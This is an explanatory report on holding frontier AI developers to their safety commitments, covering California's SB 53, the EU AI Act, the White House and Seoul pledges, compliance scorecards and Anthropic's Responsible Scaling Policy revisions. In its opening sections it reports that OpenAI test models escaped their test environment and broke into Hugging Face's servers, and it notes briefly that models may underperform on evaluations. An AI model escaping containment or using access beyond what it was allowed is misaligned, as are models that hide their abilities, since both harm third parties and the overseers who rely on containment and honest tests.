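# Holding AI Developers to Their Safety Commitments When Oversight Bodies Are Weak

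## What it takes to hold a company to a promise

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have taken on a growing number of safety obligations. They have agreed to test new models for severe risks (such as help with building biological weapons), add safeguards when tests find such risks, and tell governments about serious failures. Some of these commitments are voluntary, and others are now required by law, chiefly in California and the European Union. Regulators, prosecutors, government testing institutes and auditors are responsible for checking that the companies comply. Most of these outside bodies are young, and many lack the staff, access or legal power to do this.

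California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, testified at a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). Under the law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. The state knew about the breach because OpenAI had chosen to disclose it publicly.

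### Four sources of obligation

The duty to report incidents comes from a statute, which is the strongest basis an obligation can have. Many of the promises frontier developers have made have a weaker basis.

A public pledge, or voluntary commitment, is the weakest kind of promise in law, since no law requires the company to make or keep it. A company that breaks one risks embarrassment and perhaps the loss of some customers or staff. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that such promises can have some legal force, contrary to the common view. Courts in negligence cases consider what practice would have been reasonable, which may be more than the industry commonly does. A voluntary standard, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, could help them decide. But courts apply negligence law only after someone has suffered harm and sued, so a company that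 skips a promised safety test has little to fear from it if no one is harmed.

A safety framework is a company's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and for what it will do at each level of risk. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the core of these plans is a set of "if-then commitments", under which the company will apply a stated safeguard if a test shows that a model has reached a stated capability. In 2025, several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. But the company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found wording that leaves companies discretion and commitments put off until later, and judged that current practice serves experimentation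 better than accountability to outsiders. It also says this may be appropriate while nobody knows which safeguards will prove effective.

On its own, a framework has no more legal force than a pledge. A legislature can change that by binding each company to what it has written, as California did with SB 53. According to AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and it faces a civil penalty if it departs from its own plan. The statute lists ten subjects that the framework must address, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of models inside the company, but it does not set how low the thresholds or how strong the safeguards must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this design, in which companies devise the practices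 and government verifies their claims, because companies hold much of the relevant expertise. But the design also gives a company that expects enforcement a reason to promise less, since each additional promise is another way to break the law. New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

A company does not have that choice when the statute itself defines the duty. The EU AI Act obliges providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever they wrote in their own plans. SB 53 also contains such duties, including the 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, which shortens to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

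The ranking concerns only legal force. A statute can cover much less than a pledge does. When OpenAI breached Hugging Face, for example, the strongest type of obligation did not apply.

### Four conditions, any of which can fail alone

Holding a company to an obligation takes a clear duty, information about what the company did, a competent and independent judge, and a consequence for breach. These conditions adapt an idea from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European governance, and the article's seven-part checklist doesn't include whether the forum understands what it hears, which nobody can assume with frontier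 AI. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes a definition from Olsen that comes closer, because it includes "establishing facts" and "building and applying capabilities for sanctioning inappropriate conduct". A government has to build such capabilities in addition to passing a law.

In the Hugging Face case, the reporting duty did not apply because the event fell outside the statute's definition, even though the facts were public, an office existed to receive reports, and the statute penalized failure to file one. Vague wording can also make a promise unenforceable. If a framework promised safeguards "where appropriate", no judge could determine when the company had broken that promise.

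Even when the duty is precise and the fine is large, a breach can go unseen. A developer might skip a required test on a model that only its own staff use, and nobody outside would notice. SB 53 tries to address this problem by requiring large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. However, the developers write these summaries themselves. Publishing more would help only up to a point because, as Bovens argues, transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient. A company can publish a great deal that no particular forum is responsible for examining.

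An oversight body may also receive information and fail to use it. An official with no background in machine learning may not be able to tell whether a test of a model's knowledge of pathogens was hard enough to be informative. An auditor who can tell may have reason to keep quiet if their next contract depends on the company.

Finally, a company may face no consequences even when everyone knows about the breach and agrees that it was one. For Bovens, the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates being held to account from "non-committal provision of information". The sanction can be something other than a fine, and it can come from a different body than the one that found the fault. Ombudsmen and public audit offices, for example, usually cannot enforce their findings and leave that to parliaments. A testing institute with no power to punish can therefore still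 matter if somebody with power acts on what it finds.

### What competence consists of

To judge competently whether a company has kept a promise, an oversight body needs at least five things: technical staff, access to models and records, legal power, money, and independence. A body can have plenty of one and still be short of the rest.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, lists the legal powers of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models. The office can demand documents, evaluate models with access to their source code, and order a model off the market, all from August 2026, a year after the duties themselves began to apply. But Christoph also found the office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate", with a small unit for the riskiest models and few outside evaluators to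 call on. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, lack such powers and can test models only with the companies' consent, though Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, credit the institutes' tests with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release.

Outside examiners can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they can put questions to the model and read its answers, as any customer can. Gray-box access also shows them some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or samples of internal logs. White-box access covers everything about the model, including its training data and the numerical weights that determine its behaviour. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside evaluators get black-box access. Even white-box access doesn't include the minutes of the meeting where managers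 decided to release the model, which are the kind of records that matter most for checking many promises.

An investigator's need for money can threaten its independence. When the research nonprofit METR investigated the Hugging Face breach, its analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). An investigator without such a sum may have to accept it from the company under investigation, though this does not show that METR's findings were lenient. Independent expertise is also scarce. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify*, one has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and a third, who was an adviser, to OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between companies and auditors in either direction.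 The rule is sound, but it would shrink an already small pool of candidates.

A government can also divide the information and powers needed for competent oversight among several agencies. In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, employees may take their concerns to the Attorney General, and only the Attorney General can sue. The statute allows both offices to pass reports to other agencies but does not require it.

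### Audit, evaluation, incident report, investigation

People often use these words loosely, and a company that has undergone one kind of check can sound as though it has undergone another.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. It may show that a model can find and exploit a software flaw without help, but it cannot show whether the company applied the safeguard that its framework prescribes for such a model, or whether thieves could copy the weights. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to draw conclusions about a whole organisation from one component. A reassuring result is also weaker evidence than an alarming one, because the test may have been too easy or the model may have performed below its ability.

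In a third-party audit, someone independent of the company checks whether its conduct and claims meet a stated standard, using records, interviews and tests. Vague frameworks are a problem partly because they leave an auditor without a standard to check against. A harder limit is what Brundage and colleagues call the "completeness problem", which is that an auditor can verify every document it is given and still not know about a training run that nobody mentioned. They describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible. The public tends to expect more than this from an audit, and the conclusions can go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its systems. According to the California Assembly's analysis of an earlier version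 of SB 53, developers would have had to undergo a yearly audit of compliance with their own protocols. The enacted law requires them only to describe their approach to using third parties.

An incident report notifies an authority that a model or its safeguards failed in a way that the rules define as serious. It can reveal failures that no test anticipated, but only if the company discovers the event, recognises it as reportable and files the report. SB 53's deadline runs from discovery, so a developer that monitors its models poorly will have less to report than a careful one. The report the state receives is brief and gives the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use of a model was involved.

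An investigation begins only when somebody has a particular event or suspicion to pursue. It reconstructs what happened, who knew, and what they did about it, and it examines a single failure more deeply than the other checks do. How deep it goes depends on who sets the terms. Mission Local (2026) reported that the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effectively the company had investigated and repaired the problem. An authority with legal power can insist on an answer. Under the EU AI Act, a false or missing reply to a formal request for information is itself an offence that carries a fine.

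### When a fine deters

Whether a consequence changes behaviour is partly a matter of arithmetic. The economic analysis goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, which treats obedience to the law as something that society has to pay for. In its simplest form, a penalty deters a breach when

p × F > G

where p is the chance that an authority finds and punishes the breach, F is the size of the fine, and G is what the company gains from the breach. The formula assumes a company that counts only money and is indifferent to risk.

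In a hypothetical case, a company that breaks a promise has a 10 percent chance of being fined $1 million. The expected cost is $100,000, so any breach worth more than that is profitable on average. If skipping a month of tests lets the company launch early and earn an extra $5 million, the fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter it. If the fine stays at $1 million, even certain punishment won't deter the company, because the fine is smaller than the extra earnings.

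SB 53 caps the penalty for a single violation at $1 million. An earlier version of the bill set the cap at $10 million, according to a later California Assembly analysis. At that level, the hypothetical early launch would lose money on average once the chance of punishment passed 50 percent. The penalty clause does not specify whether a thirty-day breach counts as one violation or thirty, so the total penalty may be higher. In the EU, the maximum is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so it grows with the company.

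A weak oversight body lowers p, the probability that a breach is penalized, which is the product of three factors. Suppose outsiders learn of half of all breaches, the authority correctly identifies 40 percent of those, and it secures a penalty in half of the cases it identifies. Then p is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. Doubling any one factor doubles the deterrent, and if any factor is zero, the size of the fine makes no difference.

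Becker's reasoning seems to favour severe penalties that authorities seldom impose, because catching offenders is expensive and raising a statutory fine costs little. This approach appeals to a government that cannot afford many inspectors, but it works less well if judges and officials hesitate to impose a ruinous fine for a missing document, since raising the fine (F) then lowers the probability that it is imposed (p). The formula also leaves out consequences that no authority imposes, such as lost contracts and resignations, which can make a small fine a stronger deterrent than its amount suggests.

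This account also covers only breaches that somebody chose. Nobody at OpenAI weighed a fine against the benefits of breaking into Hugging Face. In a case like that, the prospect of a penalty can influence only the earlier decision about how much to spend on containing the test.

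## The White House and Seoul pledges: how well companies kept them

Frontier developers made their two main sets of public pledges at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Outsiders have since had time to compare those pledges with what the companies did.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to have insiders and outside experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). They also promised to share information about risks, protect model weights, reward people who report flaws, label AI-generated audio and images, publish a report on each major model, research risks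 to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

Promises about particular models were narrow in scope. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) covers only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the text covers nearly every flagship model released since, but if the frontier moves, a company in second place can release a model without having to report on it. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) instead covers models more powerful than the company's own best model. It also weakens the promise on red-teaming by requiring companies to consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

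Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul, including Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu (now Z.ai) of China. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them.

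Some of these promises are specific enough to test, but for several of those the evidence sits inside the company.

| Pledge | Wording | What would settle whether a company kept it |
|---|---|---|
| White House | "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope" | A published report, though the text sets no deadline |
| White House | "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it" | Access records, which only the company holds |
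| White House | "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" | Almost any contact would do |
| White House | "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" | Nothing definite |
| Seoul | "publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit" | A document and its date |
| Seoul | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if risks stay above the thresholds | The company's own risk assessment, against thresholds it chose |
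| Seoul | "Explain how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing risks | A public answer |

Nobody was responsible for checking whether companies kept either set of pledges. The July White House text described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. It is unclear whether a state law such as SB 53 would end them. The Seoul signatories agreed to give their home governments details too sensitive to publish, but only "as appropriate". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* notes that four developers had agreed in 2023 to let the UK's testing institute examine models before release, and that three had reportedly not done so by late April 2024. When the magazine asked whether voluntary promises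 were enough, the British government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

### Scoring the White House signatories

Wang, Huang and colleagues presented *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first comprehensive study of whether companies kept these pledges, at the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each a verbatim excerpt from the pledge, and scored all 16 companies one or zero on each. A one meant that they had found a public document from the company showing that it had done what the excerpt described. They excluded evidence from journalists, leaks and outside analysts, and stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments. The whole team resolved the disagreements, many of which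 arose because the pledges were ambiguous.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3, followed by Anthropic (80.0), Google (76.7), Microsoft (73.3), and Amazon and Meta (66.7 each). IBM scored 53.3, and Nvidia and Salesforce scored 50.0 each. Adobe probably scored 50.0 too. The paper lists it at 36.7, but the overall average is correct only if Adobe scored 50.0. Cohere scored about 43, and Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI scored 36.7 each. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13.3.

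Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 percent and eleven scored zero. Only Anthropic gave any public sign of a programme to detect insider threats. Companies averaged 34.4 percent on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and eight scored zero, which is odd because a reward scheme works only if people know about it. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government, because of their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI).

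These figures measure what companies disclosed, and their actual conduct could be better or worse. The companies promised to publish evidence of what they did only in the commitment on public reports. A company that guards its weights well but, for good security reasons, doesn't say how would still score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that for each weight-security indicator, public documents showed that at least one company had met it, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

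The scores can also overstate how well companies kept their pledges. The researchers treated the claims in company documents as true and gave credit for a positive step even when a company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Every company got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because all of them belonged to the same government consortium. Half of the companies made no audio or image models but could still get the points for labelling such content. Those four indicators are worth 13 percentage points of the total.

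A high score does not show that the pledge changed a company's behavior. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, but they would have done so anyway to sell the models. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 percent, and the September group averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories scored higher because their business practices fitted the commitments better.

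### Who met the Seoul deadline

The promise to publish a framework was easier to check, and most signatories kept it, at least in form. By about March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve companies with published frameworks, out of twenty signatories (sixteen original and four later). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists ten of the original sixteen: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. It does not list IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute or Zhipu. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit and did not finish it until August 2025.

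The Midas Project, a watchdog group, was more critical that February. It found that most signatories had failed to meet every component of the promise, and named Mistral, Meta and xAI, in a press release carried by Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). The two findings are compatible, because METR counted documents and the Midas Project also judged their contents. A company could meet the deadline with a framework that left out a threshold or a plan for stopping. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) lists Mistral and Z.ai as having signed at Seoul but still not published a framework by mid-2026, well over a year after the deadline. Neither faced a penalty, since the pledge provided for none.

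### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as its most capable model yet, and let anyone use it for free. It published no safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that the model had gone through "pre-release testing" and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, according to background notes by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that the company had not published a report because it considered the release "experimental".

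In *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) judged that the model almost certainly fell within the scope of the White House commitments. They thought Google might also be in breach of the Seoul pledge because it would not say whether it had given the model to British or American government testers.

Google published a six-page report on 16 April, three weeks after the model's March release. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* records that this version did not mention outside testing, and that on 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. A longer report came in late June. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter calling the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*.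 Google DeepMind replied that it was keeping its commitments and that its testers had included the UK AI Security Institute. It also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release.

Google could defend its timing, because neither pledge sets a deadline for publishing a report. The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because the White House text refers to "public releases" and a model that anyone can use for free is hard to describe otherwise. Google's clearest lapse was that it said nothing in April about outside testers. At Seoul, it had agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in its risk assessments, so even a statement that they took no part would have been acceptable.

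The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public gets access, to commit to a timetable for reports, and to name its testers. The original pledges lacked these terms. Other companies have used similar gaps. Nolan reported that OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", and released the report on its Deep Research tool weeks after launch.

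### The 2026 scorecard

The newest broad scorecard is the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public material and a 35-question survey that five of them answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades into scores with a maximum of 4.3.

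| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade for safety framework | Seoul pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Signed, framework published |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Signed, framework published |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Signed, framework published |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Signed, framework published |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | Signed, no framework |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | Not signed |
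| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Signed, framework published |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | Not signed |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Signed, no framework |

A company could get a low grade here without having broken a pledge. The reviewers graded companies against their own view of good practice, which goes well beyond the pledges, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had made no commitments at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute also acknowledges that it could not verify what companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful. Two indicators reflect the institute's own interests: whether a company answered its survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement the institute organised that called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

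Three years after promising to "work toward" sharing information with governments, OpenAI said in its response to the index's survey that no written policy required it to notify any outside body. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, announced in February 2026 that its members had exchanged information on threats and vulnerabilities, but did not disclose which firms had shared what. Both the companies and the forum could fairly claim to be honouring the 2023 wording. The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, largely by revising their frameworks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presented this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

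### When a broken promise is deception

In the United States, breaking a public promise can be illegal if the promise misled customers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. It has often used this rule against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

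A safety pledge is a harder case because the companies made these promises to governments, so the FTC would have to show that they also reached customers and mattered to them. That would be easier where a company had repeated the pledge in public, as OpenAI did when it posted the White House list on its website in *Moving AI governance forward*. The wording would matter too. A customer could reasonably rely on a promise to publish a report on every major model, but hardly on a promise to "work toward" something. A company that says it is keeping its pledges makes a claim about the present, which may be easier to disprove than a promise about the future. Google made such a claim in the Gemini dispute when it told TIME, "We're fulfilling our public commitments". An authority would have to settle what the commitments required before it could call that statement deceptive.

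State law may cover statements that don't look much like advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court allowed a suit under the state's consumer laws over Nike's public defence of working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Some of the statements were in press releases and letters. Nike settled the following year, so no court decided whether the statements were false.

No authority appears to have brought a deception case over the White House or Seoul pledges. Even if the FTC won such a case, the company might not pay much at first, because the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act of this kind. Instead, the agency obtains an order, and the company faces heavy penalties if it violates that order. Facebook settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises in 2011, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. SB 53 gives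 California a more direct route, because it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk whether or not they influenced a customer.

### The case for the pledges

Defenders of the pledges expected governments to act too. The administration's September 2023 fact sheet called them "an important bridge to government action" (White House). Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said they gave lawmakers "specific and concrete practices" to consider. Yoshua Bengio, who led the scientific report for the Seoul summit, told Tech Monitor that the commitments were an important step but would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

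There is some evidence for this view. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks when companies signed the Seoul pledge, but about ten months later twelve companies had. SB 53 then made publishing one a legal duty in California. It also requires each framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, the area where the White House signatories had shown the least evidence of keeping their pledges. A legislature can more easily require a practice when most of the companies concerned have already publicly agreed to it.

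The
 contribution of the pledges themselves is harder to judge. Anthropic published its framework eight months before Seoul, so lawmakers could have taken the idea directly from a company. Seoul added a deadline and a list of names, so people could see who was missing. The lapses may also have helped the case for legislation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept stumbling, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk".

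Wang and colleagues warn that a pledge can give the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing. A government that believes the illusion has less reason to legislate. In Washington, voluntary pledges have not yet led to a binding federal law on frontier safety. The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and the accord it signed with six companies in September 2026 is again voluntary.

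## Safety frameworks that companies write, judge and revise themselves

Because the Seoul signatories set their own risk thresholds, the pledge could be no stronger than the safety frameworks behind it. Anthropic wrote the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and had revised it eight times by July 2026. The February 2026 revision dropped the policy's best-known promise, which was to stop training or releasing models if Anthropic could not keep the risks acceptable.

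### How a test result becomes a decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which applied from May 2025 until that revision, set out the process in detail. It began with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would become markedly more dangerous without added safeguards. A model would cross one of them if it could significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

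Anthropic had to test a new model against the thresholds whenever it was notably more capable than the last fully tested model. Staff tested versions without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests, since a thief or a determined user might get around that training. They then wrote a report arguing that the model fell well short of each threshold. If they could not make that case for a threshold, Anthropic had to treat the model as though it had crossed that threshold. This happened in May 2025, when the company could no longer show that the weapons risk was low and switched on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3.

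ASL-3 required Anthropic to make the model hard to misuse, which it did partly with separate programs that scan questions and answers for dangerous content. It also required enough security to stop criminals and most other non-state attackers from stealing the model's weights. Staff wrote a second report arguing that the safeguards met this standard. If the safeguards fell short, the company could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Otherwise, it had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it could not train equally capable models until the security was in place.

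Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decided whether each report was good enough. In October 2024 the company appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, as Responsible Scaling Officer. The two decision-makers informed the board before going ahead, and the company published summaries when it released the model.

Anthropic therefore judged itself at every step, and where the wording was unclear, the officer or the chief executive decided what it meant. The company could ask outside experts for comments. It also promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed the policy, but this review would cover only "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

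Anthropic's record of judging its own conduct is mixed. Its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) lists several lapses it found in the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some standard techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and did not design one set of tests to show the safety margin the policy required. Outsiders would probably not have learned of these lapses if Anthropic had not published them. But Anthropic also decided that they posed minimal risk, and then rewrote the rules, doubling the interval between tests to six months and replacing the fixed margin with a looser requirement.

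In May 2025, eight days before it switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees who can get access to the systems that process the model weights. The company said the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and much less from theft by a few employees. That may well be right, but the change still made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it.

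### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divides the company's earlier commitments into two groups. Some remain as plans that the company will pursue whatever its competitors do. The more demanding ones are now recommendations for the whole industry, and the policy says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | May 2025 version | February 2026 version |
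|---|---|---|
| Security is not ready for a more capable model | "we will pause training" until it is | Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on competitors |
| Competitors have weaker safeguards | A footnote lets Anthropic lower its own requirements | Anthropic starts from lower requirements and raises them if competitors do |
| Protecting weights from theft by states | Required at the highest threshold for AI research ability | Recommended for the industry |
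| A model that can do an entry-level Anthropic researcher's job | Anthropic must explain in writing how it has made the risks acceptable | No such threshold; only a higher one remains |
| Public account of risk | Summaries when Anthropic releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers some internal models |
| Outside review of the company's reasoning | Anthropic seeks expert comments | Required only if a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has cut important information from the public report |

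Anthropic still promises to delay if it has built, or is about to build, a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level has catastrophic risk under control and its own safeguards are worse. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases, but does not require it to pause.

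The removal of the AI research threshold matters because Anthropic's models were getting close to it. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised. Two weeks later, its new policy removed the threshold. Anthropic has since revised its definition of the higher threshold twice, in April and July.

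### Anthropic's reasons

The company mainly argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if the most careful one stops while others carry on, the least careful set the pace of development. It also argues that the careful company would lose its influence over policy and its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

In announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) added reasons drawn from experience. The thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but those results were not enough to establish that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to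 act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade them.

The next reason was that governments had moved slowly, and in Washington competitiveness and growth had taken priority over safety. Anthropic also doubted that any company could meet the highest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company said it could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

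Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy and had pushed for it for about a year, explained the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without a pause that might last for years. Other people would probably have dismissed such a pause as a false alarm. He wrote that a long voluntary pause was never a core aim of these policies, but conceded that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had committed to one, and that the company was responsible for this.

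Karnofsky thinks the old policy did some good, because the pressure to meet ASL-3 made many teams cooperate on blocking misuse when they might not have otherwise. But the policy may also have drawn effort away from ordinary security work and towards protecting weights. It also put pressure on the company's risk assessments, because staff knew how burdensome it would be to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

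If the prospect of a pause biases a company's judgement of its own models, that is at least as good a reason to let somebody else judge them as it is to soften the consequence, which is what Anthropic did. Anthropic's new policy says that outside bodies should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate, but that no established organisations yet do this kind of review.

### The critics' case

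In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compare the two versions and argue that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old wording, they say, a release without adequate safeguards would have caused a scandal, but Anthropic would attract less attention if it published a report acknowledging that the risks were too high and justifying the release. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own frameworks without adopting its Risk Reports. They add that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

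Williams and Freund nonetheless came to prefer the new policy. They doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the footnote about competitors had always given it grounds not to. In 2023 the footnote covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but from the policy's second version it covered any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think it is better to admit that a promise will not be kept than to leave it in the policy. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

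Their argument for honesty is persuasive, but it also supports much of the case against voluntary frameworks. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the business, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. It needed no outside approval. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust has only a right to be consulted.

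Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, says that Anthropic's policy has focused on possible future catastrophes since its first version and neglected harm from current systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. On this view, the February revision removed little that had protected anyone.

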